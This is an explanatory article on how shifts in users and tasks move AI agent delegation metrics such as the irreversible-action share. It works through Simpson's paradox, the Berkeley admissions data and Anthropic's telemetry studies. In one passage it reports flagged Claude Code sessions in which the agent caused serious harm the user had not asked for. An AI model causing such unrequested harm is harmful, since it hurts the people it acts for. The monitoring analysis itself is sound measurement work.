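# Composition effects in AI agent delegation metrics: how new users and new tasks change the numbers

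## How a changing mix of users and tasks moves a delegation metric

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, edit files, query a database or send a message, and it usually takes many such steps to finish a job. Companies that run agents automatically collect usage records, called telemetry, and use them to compute delegation metrics, which measure how much people hand over to the agent. One example is the auto-approve rate, the share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each action. Another is the irreversible-action share, the fraction of an agent's recorded actions that nobody can undo.

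These metrics are averages over many people doing many kinds of work, so they can change even when nobody's habits do. Suppose a coding agent gains many customer-service users. More of its actions will now be emails to customers, which can't be unsent, so the irreversible-action share goes up, even if the programmers are as careful as they were last month and the customer-service staff are careful too. Statisticians call this a composition effect, or mix effect. People looking at a rising line on a chart can easily forget it, and their first guess tends to be that users have become more trusting or more reckless.

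### Actions, and what makes one irreversible

Delegation metrics usually count tool calls, each of which is a single request from the model to a single tool. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, counts tool calls on Anthropic's public interface because the company cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session of work.

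Whether a call is irreversible depends on whether the earlier state can be restored exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for this. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent acting must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file with a saved copy can meet all three requirements. An email to a customer fails the last one, and deleting the stored message afterwards doesn't help, because the customer may have read it.

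Labelling tools takes a good deal of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, from calls that only read data to those that deliver content to outsiders. Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi note that this was not an independent check, but it suggests that two reasonable people could compute rather different shares from the same log. A company can tolerate that difference if it applies the same rule every month, but if it changes the rule, the change in labels will look like a change in behaviour.

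A model typically labels the actions because the logs are far too large for people to read. The company then divides the number of irreversible actions by the total number of actions. Anthropic had Claude judge a sample of nearly a million tool calls, of which 0.8% appeared irreversible.

### Why safety teams watch the share

Irreversible mistakes can't be undone, so a rising share of irreversible actions looks like rising exposure to harm. The share attracts most attention after a safeguard launches. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, on several paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the setting replaces approval prompts with a classifier, an automated check meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If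 the irreversible-action share rose in the months after such a launch, a safety team might well conclude that users felt protected and had started to hand over riskier work.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. The idea became famous through research on cars. In the mid to late 1960s, according to Econlib, the US government mandated safety features including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the mandated devices. The economist Sam Peltzman looked for that saving in the death statistics and reported in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975) that he could not find it. His data suggested that some lives were saved inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased. In a later interview,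 Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explained that belts encourage reckless driving by making a crash less harmful to the driver, which offsets their benefit.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, credit Lave and Weber with the first statement of the hypothesis, in 1970, and Peltzman with its first rigorous application. They also write the mechanism down as a pair of equations, which, without the other influences on drivers, look like this:

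accident risk = β1 × airbag + β2 × speed

speed = β3 × airbag

Here β1 is the protection the airbag gives at a fixed speed, so it is negative. β2 is the danger of going faster, and β3 is how much faster people drive once they have the airbag. Substituting the second line into the first gives a total effect of β1 + β2β3. If drivers don't react, β3 is zero and they keep the full benefit. If they react strongly, β2β3 can cancel or outweigh the benefit. We can't tell from theory alone which of these happens.

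Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found that Peltzman's assumptions, model and data did not warrant his conclusions. He argued that other data showed the standards did reduce deaths. Winston and colleagues raised a different problem, the one that matters for agents. Most tests of the hypothesis used national, state or city totals, which can't show who bought the safer cars. If careful drivers buy them first, airbags will appear to prevent accidents that those drivers would have avoided anyway.

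So they followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or their severity, so they inferred that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. That inference is less certain than the finding about who buys the devices, because the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse and the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Twenty years later, two of the three, Maheshri and Winston (2026), argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that unobserved attitudes to risk sort drivers into safer and more dangerous settings. They know of no study based on test environments or police accident records that has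 separated this sorting from the effect of the equipment.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the seat-belt argument to safeguards for AI systems, but as an analogy and not as a measurement of AI users. Measurements of agents also have the sorting problem. Among Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Auto mode was not yet the default on customers' plans, so users or their administrators had generally opted into it. People who opt in may differ from people who don't, and may bring different work. Auto mode's classifier may well have lowered the rate of harm, but this comparison can't show by how much.

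### The arithmetic of a share

Sort the actions in a log by type of task. Let N be the number of all actions, N_k the number in task k, and X_k the number of irreversible actions among those N_k. The irreversible-action share S is the sum of the X_k divided by N. Since X_k/N equals (N_k/N) × (X_k/N_k), it follows that

S = Σ_k w_k r_k, where w_k = N_k/N and r_k = X_k/N_k.

The weights w_k make up the task mix. Each is the fraction of all actions that fall in one type of task, so the weights add up to one. Each r_k is a within-task rate, the value of the metric inside one type of task. The identity requires no assumptions about users and holds for every log and every way of sorting actions into tasks.

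The weights are based on the number of actions, not the number of jobs, so a coding job with forty file edits counts forty times as much as a job the agent finishes in one step.

An invented example log shows the identity at work. It has two tasks, coding and customer email. Coding actions are irreversible 0.5% of the time and customer-email actions 20% of the time. In the first month 98% of actions are coding and 2% are email:

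S = 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.49% + 0.40% = 0.89%

In the second month the mix is 94% coding and 6% email, and both rates stay where they were:

S = 0.94 × 0.5% + 0.06 × 20% = 0.47% + 1.20% = 1.67%

The share has nearly doubled. The whole rise is a mix effect, the part of a change that comes from a different mix of tasks or users. The rate effect, the part that comes from changes in the rates within each task, is zero.

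With two tasks, the size of a mix effect depends on how many actions shift between them and how far apart their rates are. The identity reduces to S = r_coding + w_email × (r_email − r_coding), so each percentage point of actions that moves from coding to email adds 0.195 points to the share, and four add 0.78. If the two rates were equal, a shift in the mix would not change the share. The risk of a large mix effect comes from small tasks with extreme rates. Email made up 2% of the first month's actions and 45% of its irreversible ones.

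The same rise in S could also come from a change within coding work. If the mix stays at 98/2 and the irreversible rate of coding actions climbs from 0.5% to about 1.3%, S again comes out at 1.67%. A safety team would want to know what caused that change, but they couldn't distinguish it from a change in mix using S alone. When the mix and the rates both change, S can even rise while every within-task rate falls, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

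### Where a new mix comes from

A task mix can shift because new users arrive, because old users leave, or because existing users change what they delegate. All of these can produce the same share. Take 10,000 actions in the first month of the example log and hold both rates fixed. The counts are rounded:

| | Coding actions | Email actions | Irreversible actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 9,800 | 200 | 89 | 0.89% |
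| New email users arrive | 9,800 | 626 | 174 | 1.67% |
| Coding users leave | 3,133 | 200 | 56 | 1.67% |
| Existing users switch work | 9,400 | 600 | 167 | 1.67% |

The row for departing users is different because the number of irreversible actions has fallen by more than a third, and the number of chances for lasting damage has presumably fallen too. Yet the share looks as alarming as it does in the other two cases, so a team that reports shares should also look at the counts.

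The rows also differ in whether anyone had to change their behavior. Analysts separate continuing users, who are active in both periods, from new users, who are active only in the later one. New users can arrive and old ones can leave without anyone becoming bolder. When continuing users switch, they have made a new choice, such as letting the agent send customer emails that they sent themselves last month. This may be risk compensation if the safeguard prompted it, but a new job or the end of the quarter could also explain it.

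Two small studies give some reason to expect that both users and tasks matter, although their findings differ. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) let participants work through a chat agent or do operations by hand. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, participants did not use the agent less as operations became more destructive. Deletions drew a mean of 0.386 chat interactions and updates 0.250. Reliance on the agent looked more like a stable personal tendency. If that is right, a change in who uses a product will move its delegation metrics even when the work stays the same.

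In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw. Their trust in it depended on the task, especially on whether an action was irreversible and whether outsiders would see it. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many day-to-day ones. These are stated intentions from a small group, whereas the first study recorded what people did. The two need not conflict, because people may say they wouldn't delegate irreversible actions and then do so anyway.

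### Why a steady rate is not the same as steady care

Within-task rates don't measure how careful people are, so an analyst who removes the effect of the mix still can't read off their behaviour. Suppose the 20% for customer email comes from a routine of five actions: the agent looks up the customer, reads the thread, drafts a reply, revises it and sends it. Only sending is irreversible, so the rate is 20% whether the user checks every draft or has stopped reading them.

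The rate can also change when users' behavior stays the same. If a new model takes ten actions over the same email because it checks more records first, the rate halves to 10%, though just as many emails go out. A classifier that blocks some of the sends also lowers the rate if the log counts only completed actions. A better backup system lowers it too, because under Waghmare and Sufi's rules a file edit can move to a more reversible class once the deployment reliably saves the earlier version. *Revisable by Design* (2026) goes further and treats a task's reversibility ratio as a structural property that the task's tools determine before the agent acts. On this view, the rate describes the toolset and hardly describes the user, though in real usage it also depends on which tools agents choose. Anthropic takes a middle position and calls the autonomy that agents exercise in practice "co-constructed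 by the model, the user, and the product".

A within-task rate is itself an average over different kinds of actions. The 0.5% for coding could come from a log in which 1% of coding actions are deployments to a live system, half of them irreversible, and the rest are harmless edits. If deployments grow to 2% of coding actions, the coding rate doubles to 1%. An analyst will record this change as a rate effect if they treat coding as one task, but as a mix effect if they list deployments separately.

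## Berkeley admissions in 1973 and Simpson's paradox

The same arithmetic applies to any rate that pools several groups, and its best-known example comes from university admissions. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. They wanted to know whether an applicant's sex had influenced the decision. Across the whole campus, men did better:

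| | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8,442 | 3,738 | 44% |
| Women | 4,321 | 1,494 | 35% |

Berkeley would have admitted about 277 more women if it had accepted men and women at the same overall rate, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

Popular accounts often add that somebody sued the university. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) describes a search for the court's opinion that ended with the conclusion that there had never been a case. But Bickel and colleagues warned that federal regulators would have felt justified in withholding substantial research funding based on the pooled figures.

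### Where the missing women went

Faculty in each department make most admissions decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or had turned nobody away. Four of the other 85 admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men. These results could not account for the shortfall of 277 women in the campus-wide figures.

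This happened because men and women applied to different departments, and some departments were much harder to get into than others. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. In general, the departments that attracted more women admitted a smaller fraction of all their applicants, men included.

Bickel and colleagues invented two departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare", to show that this is enough to create a gap. Machismatics admits half of its applicants and social warfare admits a third, and each treats men and women identically. But 400 of the 550 men apply to machismatics, compared with 200 of the 650 women. We can calculate the pooled rates in the same way as an irreversible-action share, with departments in place of tasks:

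men: 0.73 × 50% + 0.27 × 33% = 45%

women: 0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 33% = 38%

Two perfectly fair departments have produced a gap of seven percentage points.

To allow for where women had applied in the real data, they multiplied each department's admission rate for all applicants by the number of women who applied there, then added up the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. The departments had admitted 1,493, or 60 more, so the large gap against women became a small one in their favor. Chance would produce a difference of that size in either direction about three times in a thousand. For the four previous years, the same calculation gave results between 4 fewer women than expected and 25 more, all well within the range of chance.

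Many readers know the example from a table of six departments that is not in the 1975 paper. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* takes the table from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. The reversal appears in four of the six departments, where women had the higher admission rate. Men had the higher rate in the other two. If men and women had both applied to the departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, the average admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

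A department-by-department comparison assumes that the men and women who apply to a department are equally qualified, which Bickel and colleagues didn't test because of the practical difficulties. A corrected total close to zero wouldn't prove that every department was fair, because a department that favors men can cancel out one that favors women. Searching many departments also makes it more likely that at least one will look biased by chance. The department with the strongest evidence of bias against women had a gap that chance would produce only 69 times in 100,000, but across 85 departments, chance would produce at least one gap that extreme about 57 times in 1,000. An analyst who splits an agent's log into dozens of tasks and picks out the worst one has the same problem.

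Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole. They thought the pooled gap arose because earlier education had steered women toward more crowded and less well-funded fields. For example, departments that required more mathematics tended to be easier to enter, but fewer women had the preparation. The pooled gap was therefore poor evidence about the committees, but it was still relevant to whether women had equal access to graduate education.

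### A log in which both rates fall and the total rises

In the example log, the reversal can be complete. The task mix shifts toward email exactly as before, but this time the irreversible rate also falls in both tasks. With 100,000 actions in each month, the full log looks like this:

| | First month: actions | Irreversible | Rate | Second month: actions | Irreversible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
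| Coding | 98,000 | 490 | 0.50% | 94,000 | 376 | 0.40% |
| Email | 2,000 | 400 | 20.00% | 6,000 | 1,080 | 18.00% |
| Total | 100,000 | 890 | 0.89% | 100,000 | 1,456 | 1.46% |

The total has risen by almost two-thirds. A safety team that saw only the bottom row would probably conclude that users had become less careful, while a team that saw only the other two rows would conclude the opposite, even though both teams' arithmetic would be correct.

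This is Simpson's paradox, named after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces the idea back to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. According to Pearl, these papers and Simpson's described associations that disappear, and in 1934 Cohen and Nagel were the first to point out one that reverses. Colin Blyth introduced the word "paradox" in 1972.

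### When a reversal can happen

Write r_c and r_e for the coding and email rates in the first month and w for email's share of the actions. Add a prime to each for the second month. The total rises when

r_c′ + w′(r_e′ − r_c′) > r_c + w(r_e − r_c)

With the log's rates in percent, the left side is 0.4 + 17.6w′ and the right side is 0.89, so the total rises if w′ is more than about 2.8%. Email tripled, but growing from 2% of actions to 3% would have been enough to hide an improvement in both tasks.

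Such a reversal requires two conditions, however many tasks there are. First, the mix must shift toward tasks with higher rates. If the mix stays the same, the change in the total is Σ_k w_k(r_k′ − r_k), which is negative when every rate falls. Second, the rates must differ enough between tasks. The total always lies between the lowest and highest task rates, so it can rise only if the highest new rate exceeds the lowest old one. In the log, those rates are 18% and 0.5%. If the two rates had instead fallen from 19% and 20% to 17% and 18%, no change in the mix could have raised the total.

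These conditions make a reversal possible but don't guarantee it. If email had grown to only 2.5% of actions, the mix would have shifted toward the riskier task and the total would still have fallen, to 0.84%.

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979, published as a journal article in 1981), Lindley and Novick prove a similar result for two groups. A comparison can reverse only if group membership is associated with both the thing compared and the outcome. In the log, email is more common in the second month and is also more likely to be irreversible. At Berkeley, the departments that were harder to get into had more women applicants and more rejections.

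### A changing split in a web experiment

Simpson's paradox can also occur in randomized experiments. Companies often test a new web page by randomly sending some visitors to it and the rest to the old page. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which a change in the split reverses the result.

An invented test with round numbers shows the mechanism. The site gets 100,000 visitors a day. On the first day, the company cautiously sends 10% of them to the new page. Nothing breaks, so on the second day it sends half. The table counts visitors who buy something:

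| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 3,600 of 90,000 (4.0%) | 500 of 10,000 (5.0%) |
| Second day | 500 of 50,000 (1.0%) | 1,000 of 50,000 (2.0%) |
| Both days | 4,100 of 140,000 (2.9%) | 1,500 of 60,000 (2.5%) |

The new page did better on each day but worse overall. Five-sixths of its visitors came on the second day, when few people bought anything, compared with about a third of the old page's visitors. The daily comparisons are the reliable ones here, because the company assigned visitors at random within each day and the page's design couldn't have affected which day they came.

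A company that gradually introduces a safeguard for an agent could easily make this mistake. If the safeguard covers 10% of sessions in a week of mostly coding and 50% in a week with a lot of customer email, the pooled figures could make it look harmful even if it is useful. The company can avoid this by comparing protected and unprotected sessions within each week, or by keeping the share of protected sessions constant.

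### The same table with two right answers

So far the split figures have looked like the better guide, and it's tempting to conclude that analysts should always split. Lindley and Novick show why this is wrong. They give figures for 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment, and count the patients who recovered:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
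| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks good overall but bad for men and women considered separately. Men recovered more often than women whether or not they got the treatment, and they were more likely to get it, perhaps because the doctor distrusted it and was reluctant to give it to women. In that case sex is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A new patient would do better without the treatment, even if we don't know the patient's sex.

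Lindley and Novick then use the same numbers in a different example. The patients become plants, the treated and untreated groups become a white and a black variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety yields more overall but less among both tall and short plants. A farmer should still plant the white variety, because its plants tend to grow tall and tall plants yield more. The farmer chooses the variety before the plants grow, so comparing only plants of equal height would leave out the part of the benefit that comes from height.

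Since the numbers are identical, we can't work out from the table alone which comparison to use. We have to know that the variety affects a plant's height and that a treatment doesn't affect a patient's sex. Simpson had already noticed that the sensible answer sometimes comes from the combined table and sometimes from the separate ones. Lindley and Novick expressed the difference as a judgment about which earlier cases a new case resembles. They avoided causal language because they thought nobody had defined it well enough.

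Pearl argues that this problem has since been solved. His method starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. To find the effect of X on Y, we should split the data by Z if X doesn't cause Z, even indirectly, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Such paths create associations that aren't effects of X. In the medical story, one runs from treatment back to sex and on to recovery, so we split by sex. In the farming story, the variety causes the height, so we don't split by height.

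Splitting by Z can mislead even when Z happened before X. Suppose that two unrelated hidden causes both influence Z, and that one also influences X while the other influences Y. Splitting by Z then creates a false link between X and Y, and the pooled figures are correct. Pearl compares this to two coin tosses. They are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first means the second must be tails.

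Pearl also thinks these reversals feel impossible because people read ordinary associations as effects. An action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes, and he thinks people know this intuitively. Dong, Cai and Zhao object that it is somewhat ad hoc to stipulate that Simpson's paradox must be causal. Their objection is about what should count as the paradox, and an analyst who wants to know the effect of a safeguard needs causal assumptions either way.

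Suppose the company in the example log launched a safeguard between the two months, and it caused both rates to fall. By the theorem, the safeguard can't also have raised the total unless it changed the task mix. If the extra email came from a new group of customers who would have arrived anyway, the mix is like the patients' sex, and the team should judge the safeguard by the separate rates. If users handed over more email because the safeguard made them feel protected, the mix is like the plants' height. Task choice is then a mediator (a step on the path from the safeguard to the total), and the rise in the total is part of the safeguard's effect.

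### Splitting again can reverse the result again

An analyst who has found one reversal can't assume that the split figures are final. Pearl gives the example of a study in which students who smoke get higher grades. After an adjustment for age, smokers have lower grades in every age group, and after a further adjustment for parents' income, they have higher grades again. In principle, he writes, adding more factors can reverse any statistical relationship between two variables. He also describes a causal diagram with five such factors in which the correct answer alternates between the pooled and the split data as the analyst adds the factors one at a time, so a more detailed split isn't always closer to the truth.

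The example log can do this too. Suppose that users run the agent either on test systems, where they can restore nearly everything and most email goes to internal inboxes, or on live systems. The table divides each task accordingly:

| | First month: part of the task's actions | Irreversible rate | Second month: part of the task's actions | Irreversible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, test systems | 95% | 0.1% | 98% | 0.2% |
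| Coding, live systems | 5% | 8.1% | 2% | 10.2% |
| Email, test systems | 25% | 2% | 40% | 3% |
| Email, live systems | 75% | 26% | 60% | 28% |

All four rates have gone up. The coding rate still falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, because the share of coding actions on the kind of system with the higher rate drops from 5% to 2% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8.1% = 0.5%, and 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 10.2% = 0.4%). The email rate falls from 20% to 18% for the same reason, and the total rises from 0.89% to 1.46%. The rate therefore rises for all actions together, falls within each task, and rises within each task on each kind of system.

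The safety team has to find out why work moved to test systems before it can choose between these figures. If the safeguard sends risky jobs to a test system first, the move is part of how it protects people, and splitting the figures by system would hide that benefit. If the work moved because the company froze changes to its live systems for the holidays, the safeguard didn't cause the move, and the team should investigate why all four rates rose.

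## Anthropic's count of irreversible actions and the effect of new customers, integrations and popular uses

In the first month of the example log, 0.89% of actions were irreversible, close to the 0.8% that Anthropic found in its February 2026 study. Anthropic's figure comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude, so it represents about 8,000 irreversible calls. About 80% of the sampled calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval for certain actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

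The sample covers thousands of customers over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. It is large enough that chance alone would rarely move the 0.8% figure by more than about 0.02 percentage points. The greater uncertainty comes from how the calls were labeled and which customers were using the API in those months.

### How Claude labelled the calls

Claude looked at each tool call in context, including the conversation so far and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a customer's software gives the model). The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules, so they let Claude give answers such as "not inferable" and checked its labels against internal data where they could.

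The checks found that Claude consistently made one kind of error, which was sometimes deciding that a person was involved in a call when no one was. For example, an agent that moderates comments handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. When Claude decided that no person was involved, it was nearly always right. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The post reports no such error rate for the irreversible label.

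An error rate would be useful because small mistakes matter a lot when the share is below 1%. Let s be the true share, d the fraction of irreversible calls that Claude recognizes, and f the fraction of reversible calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. Then

measured share = s × d + (1 − s) × f

Suppose Claude correctly labels 90% of irreversible calls and mislabels 0.5% of reversible ones. A measured share of 0.8% would then mean a true share of about 0.3%, and most of the calls labelled irreversible would be reversible. If Claude instead never mislabels a reversible call but misses half of the irreversible ones, the true share is 1.6%. These error rates are invented, but they show that true shares almost five times apart could produce the same measured figure.

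Anthropic's later *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes one way such errors arise. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will identify one every time, however minor. The appendix recommends an explicit "nothing notable" option, much like the opt-out answers in the February study. It also warns that Claude's written descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because the prompt encourages clear descriptions of harm. In one project it covers, Anthropic discarded all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading. This guidance is about written descriptions rather than yes-or-no labels, so it does not show that 0.8% is too high.

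Some of the actions may also not have happened. If an agent calls a tool that places a financial trade, Anthropic can't tell from the request whether the trade went through. The company believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations, in which developers test how an agent behaves, but its labels don't separate tests from real use. A simulated trade or email can therefore count as irreversible. If a security firm ran a large batch of tests in one month, the share of irreversible actions could rise because of the tests alone.

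Even a correct label of "irreversible" doesn't measure how dangerous an action is. Anthropic also had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, while retrieving medical records for users who requested them averaged 4.4. A share of irreversible actions would count the reminders, because they can't be unsent, but could well leave out the record lookups, because they don't change the database.

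We also can't combine the headline figures to find how many calls are both irreversible and made with no person involved, which are the calls that would worry a safety team most. If 27% of calls had no person involved and the share was the same among irreversible calls, the answer would be about 0.2% of all calls. But the two percentages are also consistent with a person being involved in every irreversible call or in none.

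### How far one source can move the share

Suppose that a new source of traffic arrives and everyone else carries on as before. The source could be a customer, a product feature or a popular app. Let w be its fraction of all calls after it arrives, and s the irreversible share of its own calls. The new total is

(1 − w) × 0.8% + w × s = 0.8% + w(s − 0.8%)

The metric changes by w(s − 0.8%). For example, a new customer whose agent answers support emails might account for 2% of all calls (w), with 40% of them irreversible (s). That customer would add 0.02 × 39.2, or 0.78 percentage points, raising the total from 0.8% to about 1.6%, and would account for about half of all irreversible actions.

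The table shows how large a new source has to be to double the total:

| Irreversible share of the new source's calls | Fraction of all calls it needs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0.8% |

Lowering the share is much harder. A new source with no irreversible actions lowers the share only in proportion to its fraction of all calls, so the source would have to supply half of all calls to cut the share from 0.8% to 0.4%. A small amount of emailing can raise the share at once, so a sudden jump is a good reason to look for a new source before concluding that many users changed their habits at the same time.

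With thousands of customers, one that made 2% of all calls would be unusually large, but a type of work that many companies already do could have the same effect. If a type of work makes up a fraction w of calls, up to 0.8%/w of its calls could be irreversible given the 0.8% total, so the limit for work with 2% of calls is 40%. In the February sample, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of calls. In principle, any one of them with at least 0.8% of calls could have contained all of the irreversible actions. If a type of work with 2% of calls contained them all, and then grew to 4% of calls with its own rate unchanged, the irreversible share of all calls would double from 0.8% to 1.6%.

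Anthropic expects agents to spread from software engineering into these other fields, many of which have higher stakes than fixing a bug. It also says its reassuring averages can hide risky deployments. If agents do spread this way, the new mix of tasks will probably raise the share of actions that are irreversible. Lasting mistakes would then become more common if agents' error rates stayed the same.

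A company can check whether one customer dominates the share by leaving out each large customer in turn and recomputing it. In the example, the support company's irreversible calls account for 0.78% and 0.02% of all calls, so leaving it out gives (1.58% − 0.78% − 0.02%)/0.98, which is 0.8% again. Outsiders usually can't do this. To protect privacy, the study drops any group of similar calls that comes from too few customers, so one large, unusual customer could presumably affect the overall figure without its work appearing in the published groups.

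The figure for human involvement also depends on the mix of tasks. In the API sample, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If ten percent of all calls shifted from the simplest tasks to the most complex, the overall figure would fall by two percentage points, with no change in supervision at either level. Anthropic suggests that it's harder to approve every step of a long job. It also suggests that complex jobs may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, in which case the gap partly reflects who is using the product.

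### Calls, sessions and jobs

The size of a source also depends on what the analyst counts. Imagine a log with two sessions. In the first, an agent makes 200 calls while it writes and tests a program, and one of them publishes the program to the public. In the second, it makes five calls to answer a customer, and one of them sends the email. Now suppose that the agent tests the program more thoroughly and makes 400 calls instead of 200, with everything else the same:

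| Measure | Coding session has 200 calls | Coding session has 400 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible share of all calls | 2 of 205 (0.98%) | 2 of 405 (0.49%) |
| Sessions with an irreversible action | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Average of the two sessions' own shares | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Number of irreversible actions | 2 | 2 |

The share of calls halves even though the agent published the same program and sent the same email. The extra testing might make the published program safer, but the lower share doesn't measure that.

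Counting sessions avoids this problem but creates others. A session with fifty sent emails counts the same as a session with one. Longer sessions also have more chances to include an irreversible action. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a session of n calls includes at least one irreversible call with probability 1 − 0.992^n. That is 4% for five calls, 80% for 200 and 96% for 400. If users start giving the agent longer jobs, the share of sessions with an irreversible action can rise sharply while the share of calls that are irreversible stays the same.

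The number of actions varies enough between real sessions for this to matter. According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each user prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. A typical session might therefore have about 40 actions, while a single prompt in another session could set off more than twice as many.

Counting tool calls instead of sessions also changes the task mix. In the two-session example, coding is half of the sessions but 98% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with many calls, so software engineering could be nearly half of the API's tool calls but a much smaller share of the jobs customers give their agents. The company can't simply recompute the 0.8% for whole jobs because it has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions.

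The best unit depends on the question. To estimate how many lasting mistakes might happen in a month, a safety team needs the number of irreversible actions and a rough estimate of how often they go wrong. To learn how often users let an agent take an irreversible action, the team would do better to count sessions or jobs and compare jobs of similar length. The share of calls that are irreversible describes the agent's overall activity, including every file it reads.

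### New tools and new business customers

The mix of tasks can change quickly. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) compared samples of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Between early 2025 and August, the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources for information grew from 0.03% to 0.49%, and the share about internet and library research grew from 0.003% to 0.27%. Appel and colleagues think this growth was probably due to the launch of web search in March and a Research mode in April.

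The timing is consistent with the new features causing the increase, but Anthropic had no comparison group of users without them. It also changed the model that classified the conversations, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4. When a category starts at three conversations in 100,000, a slight change in how its definition is applied can multiply its size. Still, adding web search to a chatbot very likely led to more searching.

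These features would hardly change the share of irreversible actions, because searching only reads information. An extra 0.73% of calls for search would lower the 0.8% share by less than 0.01 percentage points. But if an integration that sends messages grew as search did, from 0.03% to 0.49% of calls, and 40% of its calls sent something to an outsider, it would raise the share by 0.18 points, to almost 1%. If a company added both kinds of tool in the same quarter, the messaging tool would probably account for most of the change in the metric, even if far more people used search.

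It is less clear whether such a rise counts as a change in behavior. Appel and colleagues read their data as evidence that new features made new kinds of work possible, rather than just speeding up the adoption of existing kinds. Someone who was always willing to let an agent send invitations couldn't do so until the agent had access to a calendar. The first invitation then appears in the log as a new irreversible action, though the person's attitude to risk hasn't changed. Recomputing the share without the new tool's calls shows whether the rest of the log has changed too.

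Business customers have also changed what they use Claude for. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found that the share of API transcripts about office and administrative work rose by three percentage points to 13% from August to November 2025. They take this as a sign that businesses are increasingly automating routine work such as managing email, processing documents, maintaining customer records and scheduling.

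Computer and mathematical tasks, most of which involve coding, also grew over the same period, from 44% to 46% of API transcripts. Since shares add up to 100%, all other kinds of work together must have lost about five points. An analyst who tracked only the coding share would have seen a slight rise and might have expected fewer irreversible actions.

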